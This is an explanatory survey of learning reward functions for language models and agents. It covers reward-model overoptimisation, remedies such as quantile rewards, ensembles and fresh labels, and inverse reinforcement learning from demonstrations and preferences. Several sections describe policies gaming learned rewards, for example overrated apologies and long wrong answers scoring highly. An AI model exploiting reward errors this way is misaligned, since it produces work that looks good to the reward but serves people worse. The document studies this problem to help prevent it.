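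They also identify errors that usually do little harm. One is a wrong reward that is still below the starting policy's average reward, unless the output is actually among the best. Another is a wrong reward for an output that the starting policy almost never produces. The longer training runs, the rarer that output must be at the start for the error to stay harmless, and the required probability shrinks exponentially. With enough optimisation, a rare output with a wrong reward can become the policy's main output. Their mathematical model has one prompt and exact gradients.

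### How training finds the overrated outputs

An output can get a high learned reward because it is good or because the reward model overestimates its quality. Optimising a policy for this reward finds both kinds of output, and stronger optimisation finds more unusual errors. The result is overoptimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* gives a small example. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) considers three outputs and a learned reward made up of 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature:

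| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Irrelevant feature | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The learned reward correctly orders about 92% of pairs of different outputs drawn from the starting policy, because that policy rarely produces C. But C is the worst output, and a policy that maximises the learned reward always produces it. The error is small on the starting policy's outputs but leads to a large loss after training.

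Applying the formula for the penalised policy to these numbers shows what happens on the way:

| Penalty weight β | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| No penalty | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first, training mostly replaces B with A, which is an improvement. Once B has almost disappeared, the only way to gain more reward is to replace A with C. The learned reward doesn't reveal this change because it increases from each row of the table to the next.

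Real reward models have similar weaknesses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an example in which a long response with many reasoning steps scored higher than 99.8% of the responses, although its answer was wrong.

### The 2022 scaling study

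Researchers had seen overoptimisation many times before anyone measured it carefully, because tracking true quality takes a great many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They labelled 100,000 comparisons using its "gold" scores, and used most of them to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked how the gold score changed.

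They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the new policy and the starting one, which is the average of log(π/ρ) over the new policy's outputs. If d is its square root, the gold score followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-N sampling,
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

α and β are constants fitted to the results, and this β is unrelated to the penalty. For best-of-N sampling, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples.

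Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Larger policies gained less from the optimisation but overoptimised by about the same amount.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the learned reward doesn't explain why the gold score falls instead of levelling off. Suppose the learned reward equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An output whose learned reward is 4 points above average will then be, on average, 2 points above average in true quality, since half of its lead is noise. The learned reward overstates the improvement, but a higher reward still means higher quality on average.

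Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better among the labelled examples, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher. The policy then writes answers far longer than any the raters saw, even though the extra length no longer improves them.

The penalty for leaving the starting model let the policy reach a higher learned reward at a given KL divergence but did not change the gold score at that divergence. Its effect was like stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result could depend on their settings. Their study also leaves out human raters' mistakes, because the gold model was correct by definition.

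Two years later, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reported the same pattern for DPO and similar methods, so overoptimisation doesn't require a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for response length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

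### How much optimisation the labels can support

The 2022 study found no simple formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence that the policy may use, and σ the standard deviation of true quality. In their model, quality follows a normal distribution and each comparison is relevant to a fraction p of prompts. The largest possible gain is then roughly

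σ · √(2 · min{K, log(pM)}).

More optimisation helps while K is below log(pM). Beyond that limit, the labels contain no more information about which outputs are best, and further optimisation risks exploiting errors. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the limit by only log 2, or about 0.69.

The researchers tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. It labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, which they used to train reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They then varied the number of samples in best-of-N and recorded the peak true reward. For the smallest reward model, √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log M by only about 40%.

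For that reward model, log M fitted almost as well as the square root of M (99.0%), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The data therefore show clearly that returns diminish sharply, but show the exact curve less clearly. Aouad and colleagues didn't test human preferences or train policies by reinforcement learning.

### Errors among the best outputs

A strongly optimised policy mostly produces outputs with high learned rewards, so reward errors among those outputs should do the most harm. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) quantify this harm. They define an output's true quality as the share of the starting policy's outputs that it beats, and assume that the learned reward rearranges these values. From this they derive an exact formula for the trained policy's win rate against the starting policy.

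Suppose one learned reward reverses the order within the best half of outputs, and another reverses the order within the worst half. Each gets 75% of pairs right. The formula gives these win rates:

| Penalty weight β | Correct reward | Best half reversed | Worst half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66% | 60% | 63% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 63% | 79% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 55% | 95% |

With little optimisation, reversing the order of the worst half has a similar effect to reversing the best half. With strong optimisation, reversing the worst half does almost no harm, while reversing the best half removes nearly all the benefit. LambdaRank puts extra weight on the top of the list, which would suit a strongly optimised policy.

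Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reward can come close to the ideal win rate if it orders the best 10% of outputs correctly, even when it scores the rest wrongly. Their calculation assumes that outputs of equal quality always get equal rewards, so it leaves out errors such as extra reward for an apology that doesn't improve the output. To order the best outputs correctly, a reward model must also be able to identify them.

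An error doesn't have to reverse the order of the best outputs to cause trouble. It is enough for the rewards of bad outputs to vary more. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) studies questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose the rewards of right answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3. If both follow normal distributions, a random right answer beats a random wrong one 73% of the time. But the very highest rewards belong mostly to wrong answers. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at around

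n = exp(gap in means² / (2 × gap in standard deviations²)) = exp(1 / 0.18),

or about 260 samples. This is a rough scale, not the exact number at which accuracy peaks.

### Ranks, quantiles and bounded rewards

Some remedies change the reward values without changing their order. A *quantile reward* replaces an output's learned reward with the share of the starting policy's outputs for the same prompt that score lower. A developer can estimate it by sampling 100 responses from the starting policy and calculating the fraction that score lower than the new one. If there are no ties, the starting policy's quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, with a variance of about 0.083. No prompt then gives nearly identical rewards to all its outputs, and none dominates training because its rewards happen to be large.

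Quantiles, like the ranks that RELIS uses, discard information about the size of the gaps between scores. They also turn negligible differences into large ones. If 100 responses to a simple question are equally good, their quantiles still run from 0 to 1, and the policy learns from noise.

A bounded transformation limits how much the policy can gain from an extreme reward. One option is logistic(r − c), where r is the learned reward of the output and c is that of a reference response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the probability that the output is preferred to the reference. Raising r from c + 4 to c + 8 increases the transformed reward only from 0.982 to 0.9997, so training does little to push the policy toward overrated outputs with extreme rewards. But the transformation also shrinks the differences between good and excellent outputs, which reduces the reward variance.

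Neither method can correct a wrong ranking, so output C in the three-output example would still come first. Razin and colleagues also point out that earlier proposals for transforming rewards or combining reward models didn't account for the effect on policy-gradient training.

### Ensembles and caution

If several reward models learn from different samples of the data or different random starts, their disagreement can reveal outputs that the labels say little about. An ensemble can use the average reward minus a penalty for disagreement:

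cautious reward = mean − λ × standard deviation.

Suppose an ordinary output has a mean reward of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, while an unusual one has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. If we subtract λ standard deviations from each mean, with λ set to 1, the ordinary output scores 1.8 and the unusual one scores 1. Uncertainty is a reason for caution when developers optimize a policy against the reward, but it is a reason to pick an output when they are choosing which ones people will judge.

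Zhu and colleagues proved that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where a policy trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided that the labelled data adequately cover good behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, lists ensembles as a practical remedy, and Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation. One of these is *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking* (Eisenstein and others, 2023). An ensemble can still fail because models trained on the same labels can share the same mistake. For example, if every model scores apologies too highly, comparing their scores won't reveal the error.

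*From Curiosity to Caution* uses a separate score for how unfamiliar a response is. The score flagged the long wrong answer, probably because the answer broke the usual formatting rules. If so, a wrong answer in the usual format might pass. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* gives the reward model access to the policy's internal states, which differed markedly between normal responses and ones that exploited the reward.

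### Fresh labels on the policy's own outputs

The most direct remedy is to have people judge the outputs that the policy has started to produce. Ziegler and colleagues found that this clearly improved summaries but made no difference on simpler tasks. In their scaling study, Gao, Schulman and Hilton predict that splitting training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by βd log k. They didn't test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round.

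In the Pythia experiment, the researchers measured a benefit even though their labels came from the starting policy and they didn't refresh them. Replacing all the dataset's pairs with pairs of the policy's own outputs raised accuracy on those outputs from 58.7% to 66.0% and doubled the reward variance, but lowered accuracy on the dataset from 76.2% to 63.0%. A mixture in which 75% of the pairs were the policy's own outputs kept almost all the benefit and lost only 3 points of accuracy on the dataset.

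A policy's own outputs contain few excellent examples, so Zhang and colleagues take responses from stronger models. To keep the reward from depending on those models' superficial habits, they have GPT-4.1 compare two responses and turn the differences into a rubric with weighted criteria. Another model checks which criteria a response meets.

An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with rubrics from different sources, and GPT-4.1 compared its answers with those of a stronger version of the same model. On medical questions, the trained model won 21.7% of comparisons with the initial rubrics. Refining the rubrics with one pair of good responses raised this to 22.4%, with one pair of great responses to 26.5%, and with four varied pairs of great responses to 34.4%. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, which could inflate the win rates. But scores on a medical benchmark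 with expert-written criteria also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351, so GPT-4.1's bias probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its pairwise accuracy on a benchmark. Razin and colleagues tested this practice with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores were 90.9, 88.4, 74.5 and 65.4. They used each one to train several Pythia and Llama policies and measured the rise in true reward. No reward model, including the most accurate, was best for every policy.

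The reward model with the lowest score had the highest reward variance for every policy. It produced the largest rise in its own reward but not the largest rise in true quality, so high variance can't make up for poor accuracy. The researchers also cite three earlier studies in which more accurate reward models didn't necessarily lead to better language models.

Shang and colleagues developed versions of accuracy that account for how much each wrong ordering would harm the policy in training. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

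Such measures depend on the policy, so they can't produce a single ranking of reward models for everyone. A developer who only needs best-of-N sampling can rely more on accuracy if the test uses outputs from the policy that will be sampled, including the rare ones that a large N will turn up. For reinforcement learning, a short training run followed by human judgements of the results is a more direct test than any benchmark of fixed pairs, though it would miss reward errors that the policy exploits only after longer training.

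## How this differs from learning from expert demonstrations

The rewards described so far were all learned from judgements of outputs. Inverse reinforcement learning, which inspired RELIS, learns a reward from an expert's behaviour instead. It reverses the ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which is to find a policy that does well under a given reward. The inverse problem is to find a reward under which the behaviour of a given policy, or a sample of that behaviour, is good.

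### From behaviour to a reward

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied experts whose behaviour is optimal. In the simplest case, the learner knows what the expert does in every situation and how each action changes the situation. For any candidate reward, the learner can then work out the value of each situation, which is the total reward the expert would collect from there on, with later rewards counting for slightly less. The candidate fits the expert if, in every situation,

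average value after the expert's action ≥ average value after any other action.

Suppose a robot can move between a hall and a kitchen, and its owner always steers it to the kitchen and keeps it there. The condition then reduces to R(kitchen) ≥ R(hall). Rewards of 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall satisfy it, as do 100 and 99, or 0 and 0. A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any expert's demonstrations, because it makes all behaviour equally good.

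Ng and Russell therefore needed extra criteria, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. The reward should separate the expert's action from the next-best one by as much as possible, within a limit on the size of the rewards, and it should be zero in most situations. If we use only the first criterion and limit rewards to between −1 and 1, the kitchen gets 1 and the hall gets −1, even though nothing in the owner's behaviour shows that the hall is unpleasant.

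Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aimed for a policy as good as the expert's, whether or not the learner finds the true reward. They give the example of motorway driving, in which people trade off speed, safe distances and lane changes without being able to write down the weights. Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. A policy's total reward then depends only on how much of each feature it accumulates on average. If a policy matches the expert's feature totals, it earns as much as the expert does, whatever the weights are. The method works as follows:

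1. Start with any policy and measure its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if the margin is below a chosen tolerance.
4. Otherwise, train the best policy for those weights, measure its feature totals, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

At the end, the designer can inspect the policies and choose one, or the program can pick one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average feature totals close to the expert's. Abbeel and Ng prove that the method stops after a limited number of rounds. They also give a number of demonstrations that is enough even in the worst case. With ten features, about 12,000 demonstrations guarantee, with 95% probability, that the policy's total reward falls short of the expert's by no more than a tenth of the largest possible total, though far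 fewer may be enough in practice.

Many different policies can have the same feature totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the distribution over behaviour that matches the expert's totals and is otherwise as random as possible. When actions have predictable results, a path y then has probability

P(y) = e^r(y) / Z, where Z is the sum of e^r over all possible paths.

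Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and the expert may sometimes take a path with a lower reward. Training compares the expert's feature totals with the totals the model predicts. If taxi drivers average two left turns per trip and the model predicts three, training lowers the reward for left turns.

Ziebart and colleagues tested this on about 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. They learned a reward function for different roads and turns from a fifth of the usable trips and predicted routes for the other 7,403. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for a prediction based on the fastest route. The drivers didn't have to label anything, since GPS had recorded their trips.

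### Demonstrations and preferences as choices

Demonstrations and preferences fit the same formula. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat both as choices from a set of options C:

P(person chooses y from C) = e^(β·r(y)) / Σ e^(β·r(y′)), summed over all y′ in C.

The constant β measures how reliably the person picks outputs with high rewards. If C contains two outputs and β is 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model, and applying it repeatedly to the outputs that remain after each choice gives the Plackett-Luce model. For a demonstration, C contains every output that the expert could have produced. As β grows, the probability of choosing anything but the best option approaches zero, which matches Ng and Russell's assumption of an optimal expert.

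The same formula also applies to less obvious kinds of feedback, such as switching off a robot. The person has chosen stopping over continuing, so the robot can treat the shutdown as a comparison between those two options.

The size of C determines how hard the reward is to fit. The sum has two terms for a preference, but it can have 60 billion for a demonstration of a five-sentence summary, and it has about 10^470 for a response of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000. Ziebart and colleagues could handle a network of more than 300,000 road segments because paths share segments, which lets a program add up the terms segment by segment. They also limited the sum in their experiment to a smaller set of reasonable routes. A reward for a whole summary generally doesn't split up this way, because the value of each sentence depends on the others.

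Learners can estimate the sum from a sample, but a random sample mostly contains poor outputs, which contribute little to it. A policy trained on the current reward gives a better sample, but it has to be updated as the reward changes. Abbeel and Ng's method also trains a new policy in every round. A preference-based learner can fit its reward before training any policy, as RELIS does, though it may later need new labels for the policy's outputs.

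A demonstration takes more computation to learn from, but it can be far more informative. A preference carries at most one bit, while a choice among 60 billion equally likely options would carry about 36. To get this advantage, the learner has to know what the options were, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about them can lead to a worse reward. If a journalist leaves out the background to a story because of a 100-word limit, a learner that assumes a 200-word limit will infer that readers dislike background. With a preference, the learner already knows both options.

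It also matters whether the model treats the expert as choosing a whole path or one step at a time. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. A model of choices among whole routes gives each route a probability of 1/3, while a model of choices at each junction gives the separate route 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. On the taxi data, the whole-route model predicted at least 90% of the driver's route for 53.0% of trips, compared with 50.4% for the junction model.

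### Performing and judging

Whether good demonstrations or good judgements are easier to obtain depends on the task. Taxi companies collect demonstrations as a by-product of their work, and the internet contains plenty of competent writing. But somebody has to read the articles to write a reference summary. Böhm and colleagues describe such summaries as expensive, ratings of existing summaries as easier to obtain, and preferences as cheaper still.

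People often have to steer robots with a keyboard or joystick, so a clumsy demonstration may reflect the controls rather than what the person wants. Even a skilled demonstration may not show what the person wants. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier finding that people don't want autonomous cars to drive as aggressively as they drive themselves. A reward learned from their driving would reproduce the aggression, but one learned from their judgements of a car's driving might not.

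Judges can be wrong too. A reader may prefer a fluent summary with an invented fact to a clumsy but accurate one because checking the fact takes time. An expert who had read the article closely would probably not have invented it. Demonstrations therefore work best when people can do the task well but can't easily check someone else's work.

Demonstrations also contain little information about bad outputs. Suppose a careful expert always produces summary A. That behavior fits rewards of 3, 2 and 0 for A, B and C, but it also fits rewards of 3, 0 and 2. The difference doesn't matter for a policy that already produces A, but it does for one that can only produce B or C. One comparison between B and C would improve that policy more than another demonstration of A.

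A policy learned from demonstrations can do better than the expert if it maximises the inferred reward instead of matching the expert's behaviour. For example, if an expert writes an excellent summary 60% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, the maximum-entropy formula with β = 1 puts the excellent summary 0.69 points above the mediocre one and 1.79 above the bad one. A policy that maximises this reward always writes the excellent summary, so it beats the expert's average. However, Abbeel and Ng guarantee only that the learned policy will do about as well as the expert, and a maximum-entropy policy that matches the expert's feature totals also matches the expert's mistakes on average.

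This works only if the expert's mistakes are occasional. If every expert makes the same mistake, the learner will treat it as a goal. Learning from preferences avoids this limit because people can prefer an output they could never have produced, as in the backflip experiment. It is still limited by the judge's ability to tell good outputs from excellent ones.

### Rewards that the data can't tell apart

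Even unlimited data may not determine the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what remains uncertain for each kind of data. It assumes that people behave exactly as the learner's model predicts, and that the learner knows how noisy their choices are.

One source of uncertainty is *potential shaping*. It gives every situation s a number Φ(s) and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by

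γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the factor by which later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 1 and a taxi earns an extra point for every block closer to its destination and loses a point for every block farther away. All complete trips with the same start and destination gain the same total, because detours cancel out. The best route therefore stays the same, and nobody can detect the extra points by watching which routes the driver takes.

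The table shows what each kind of data leaves uncertain. A "run" is a complete attempt at a task, such as one taxi trip, and a "clip" is any part of a run. Rewards for situations that can never arise also remain unknown in every row.

| Unlimited data | Rewards that remain possible |
|---|---|
| Runs by an optimal expert | any that make exactly the expert's actions optimal wherever the expert goes |
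| Runs by a noisy expert | any that differ by shaping, or in how they divide an action's average reward among its random outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of runs | any that differ by shaping that changes every run's total by the same amount |
| Noisy comparisons of clips | only the true reward |
| Error-free comparisons of clips | at least every positive multiple of the true reward |

Noisy comparisons of clips do best because shaping changes the totals of clips that stop at different places. This result assumes that people compare clips of every length, including a single step against no step, but Christiano and colleagues showed people short clips of about the same length. If two clips have exactly the same length, adding a point to every step doesn't change the comparison.

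The noisy comparisons in the table are more informative than the error-free ones because the frequency of mistakes indicates how far apart two rewards are. This depends on the noise following the formula exactly, and Skalse and colleagues point out that many other kinds of noise would not reveal these distances.

For a summary or a response that people judge as a whole, noisy demonstrations and noisy comparisons are equally informative with unlimited data, because both determine the reward up to a constant for each input. With a limited number of labels, they differ greatly. If β is 1 and an output's reward is 10 points below the best, the expert produces it about once for every 22,000 times they produce the best one. A learner would need a very large number of demonstrations to estimate that output's reward accurately, but far fewer labels if they compared it with outputs of similar quality.

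An optimal expert's runs leave the most uncertainty about the reward, but they can be enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment, including in some cases where error-free comparisons aren't. Suppose a taxi can take a main road, which always takes 30 minutes, or a shortcut, which takes 20 or 60 minutes with equal probability. Passengers who never make a mistake prefer 20 minutes to 30 and 30 to 60. We can't tell from these preferences whether the shortcut is worth the risk, but if an expert driver takes the main road, we can infer that it isn't. The preferences give only the order of the outcomes, and squaring a reward can change the best policy without changing that order.

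The advantage disappears when the environment changes. The learner can infer at most the average reward of taking the shortcut from the driver's choices, not the separate rewards for a clear road and a traffic jam. If jams become rare, the learner can't calculate the new average. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the reward can depend on an action's outcome and the probabilities of an action's outcomes change, the learned reward for that action could be anything, even with unlimited demonstrations. Noisy comparisons of clips avoid this problem as long as the new environment contains no events that were impossible in the old one.

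Combining two kinds of data reduces uncertainty about the reward only if each kind rules out rewards that the other allows. According to Skalse and colleagues, most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, so collecting data in several environments may help more than combining kinds of data. But labels are scarce in practice, and experiments that combine demonstrations with preferences mostly use the demonstrations to reduce the number of labels needed.

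### Combining the two

Jeon and colleagues simulated a learner that could choose which kind of feedback to request. Demonstrations were the best choice at first, when the learner had almost no information about the reward, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning it.

Ibarz and colleagues had already used this order in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), starting with demonstrations by human players and then collecting preferences between clips. Their programs, trained without access to the game's score, beat pure imitation in seven of nine games and reached superhuman scores in two.

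Palan and colleagues did the same with robots, where human time is scarcer. Their method, DemPref, uses a demonstration to estimate which reward weights are plausible, then asks the person to choose between pairs of movements. It picks each pair so that either answer will rule out many of the remaining weights. In simulation, one demonstration greatly reduced the number of questions needed. The table compares how many questions the learner needed to reach the same accuracy with and without the demonstration.

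| Task | With one demonstration | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10 | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 | 35 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 10 | 20 |

On the arm task, three demonstrations worked worse than one, which the researchers attribute to the lower quality of the demonstrations there. Several poor demonstrations can make the learner confident in the wrong weights, which the preferences then have to correct.

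In a separate experiment without demonstrations, Palan and colleagues compared ranking all the movements shown with picking only the best, over 25 questions each. Rankings led to faster learning on both tasks tested, and ranking three movements worked as well as picking the best of five. The answers were simulated, so the advantage of ranking could be smaller with real people.

They also used the demonstration as one of the options in each question. Whenever the person preferred a new movement, it replaced the demonstration in the next question. This helped most when the demonstration was poor. On the driving task, it took well over 25 ordinary questions to match the result of ten of these.

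Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm to reach a target, keep low and avoid an obstacle. Each person used inverse reinforcement learning with five demonstrations, and DemPref with one demonstration and 15 preferences. Significantly more people thought the DemPref robot did the task better, and significantly more said they would rather use DemPref (p = 0.02 for both). Many had struggled to steer the arm. In several cases, the reward learned from demonstrations alone put so much weight on avoiding the obstacle that the arm didn't try to reach the target when the obstacle was closer to the robot than in training.

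This result supports adding preferences when demonstrations are poor, but the study tested only one task with a small group. Participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use, and several complained about waiting around 45 seconds for each question. Palan and colleagues also expect better features and more varied training setups would have helped the demonstration-only method.

### Ranking the demonstrations themselves

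People can often rank attempts at a task even if nobody can demonstrate it well. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, a method that learns from such rankings. T-REX cuts clips from demonstrations ranked from worst to best and fits a reward function to pairs of clips with the Bradley-Terry loss, treating the clip from the better demonstration as the winner. It then trains a policy on that reward. On Atari games and simulated robots, the policy often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration.

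A ranking makes this possible because it shows what changes as performance improves. If the number of bricks broken rises across demonstrations that score 100, 200 and 300 points, the learned reward can keep rising with that number, and the policy can learn to break more bricks than any demonstrator did. Standard inverse reinforcement learning would treat all three demonstrations as attempts by a near-optimal player and average out the differences between them.

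T-REX relies on the same kind of extrapolation that can lead a reward model to overrate long answers. Its success in these tests shows that the trends in the demonstrations usually continued in the right direction.

D-REX, which Brown, Goo and Niekum published later in 2019, doesn't need anyone to rank the demonstrations. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator, then runs that policy with more and more random actions mixed in, and ranks behaviour with fewer random actions higher. The method can significantly outperform the demonstrator, but only if random actions make the behaviour worse, which is plausible for a skilled demonstrator and much less so for one who is hardly better than chance.

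### Demonstrations for language models

Language models learn from demonstrations through supervised fine-tuning, which makes expert-written responses more probable without using a separate reward. Because the model produces one token at a time, it only has to sum over its vocabulary at each step, not over all 10^470 possible responses. Fine-tuning produces a policy, but it doesn't produce the function for scoring other outputs that further training by trial and error requires.

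*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) tries to learn a reward function from expert demonstrations. It trains a critic to distinguish the expert's answers from the policy's, and trains the policy to produce answers that the critic classifies as the expert's. On number puzzles, mathematics problems and poetry, the method did better than other approaches that need no answer-checking program. In effect, it turns each demonstration into a comparison that the expert is assumed to win. This assumption is reasonable while the policy is weak, but it produces wrong labels once some of the policy's answers are better than the expert's.

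The term "inverse reinforcement learning" is also now used more broadly. The 2025 survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* uses it for learning reward models from human data in general, including preferences. In that sense, RELIS is a form of inverse reinforcement learning.

### The expert examples inside RELIS

RELIS still relied partly on expert examples. Gao and colleagues used ROUGE as the oracle, so the people who wrote the reference summaries influenced every label the learner saw.

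RELIS used the references as a standard for scoring other summaries, good and bad, rather than as demonstrations, so one set of references was enough to rank thousands of summaries. It didn't assume that a reference was the best summary the program could produce. The scores gave the learner detailed information about poor outputs, which ordinary demonstrations lack, but that information depended on ROUGE being a sensible way to compare a summary with a reference.

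Böhm and colleagues removed this dependence by fitting the reward to people's ratings. The rated summaries still included human-written references, but raters judged them on the same scale as the machine-written ones and could score them lower.
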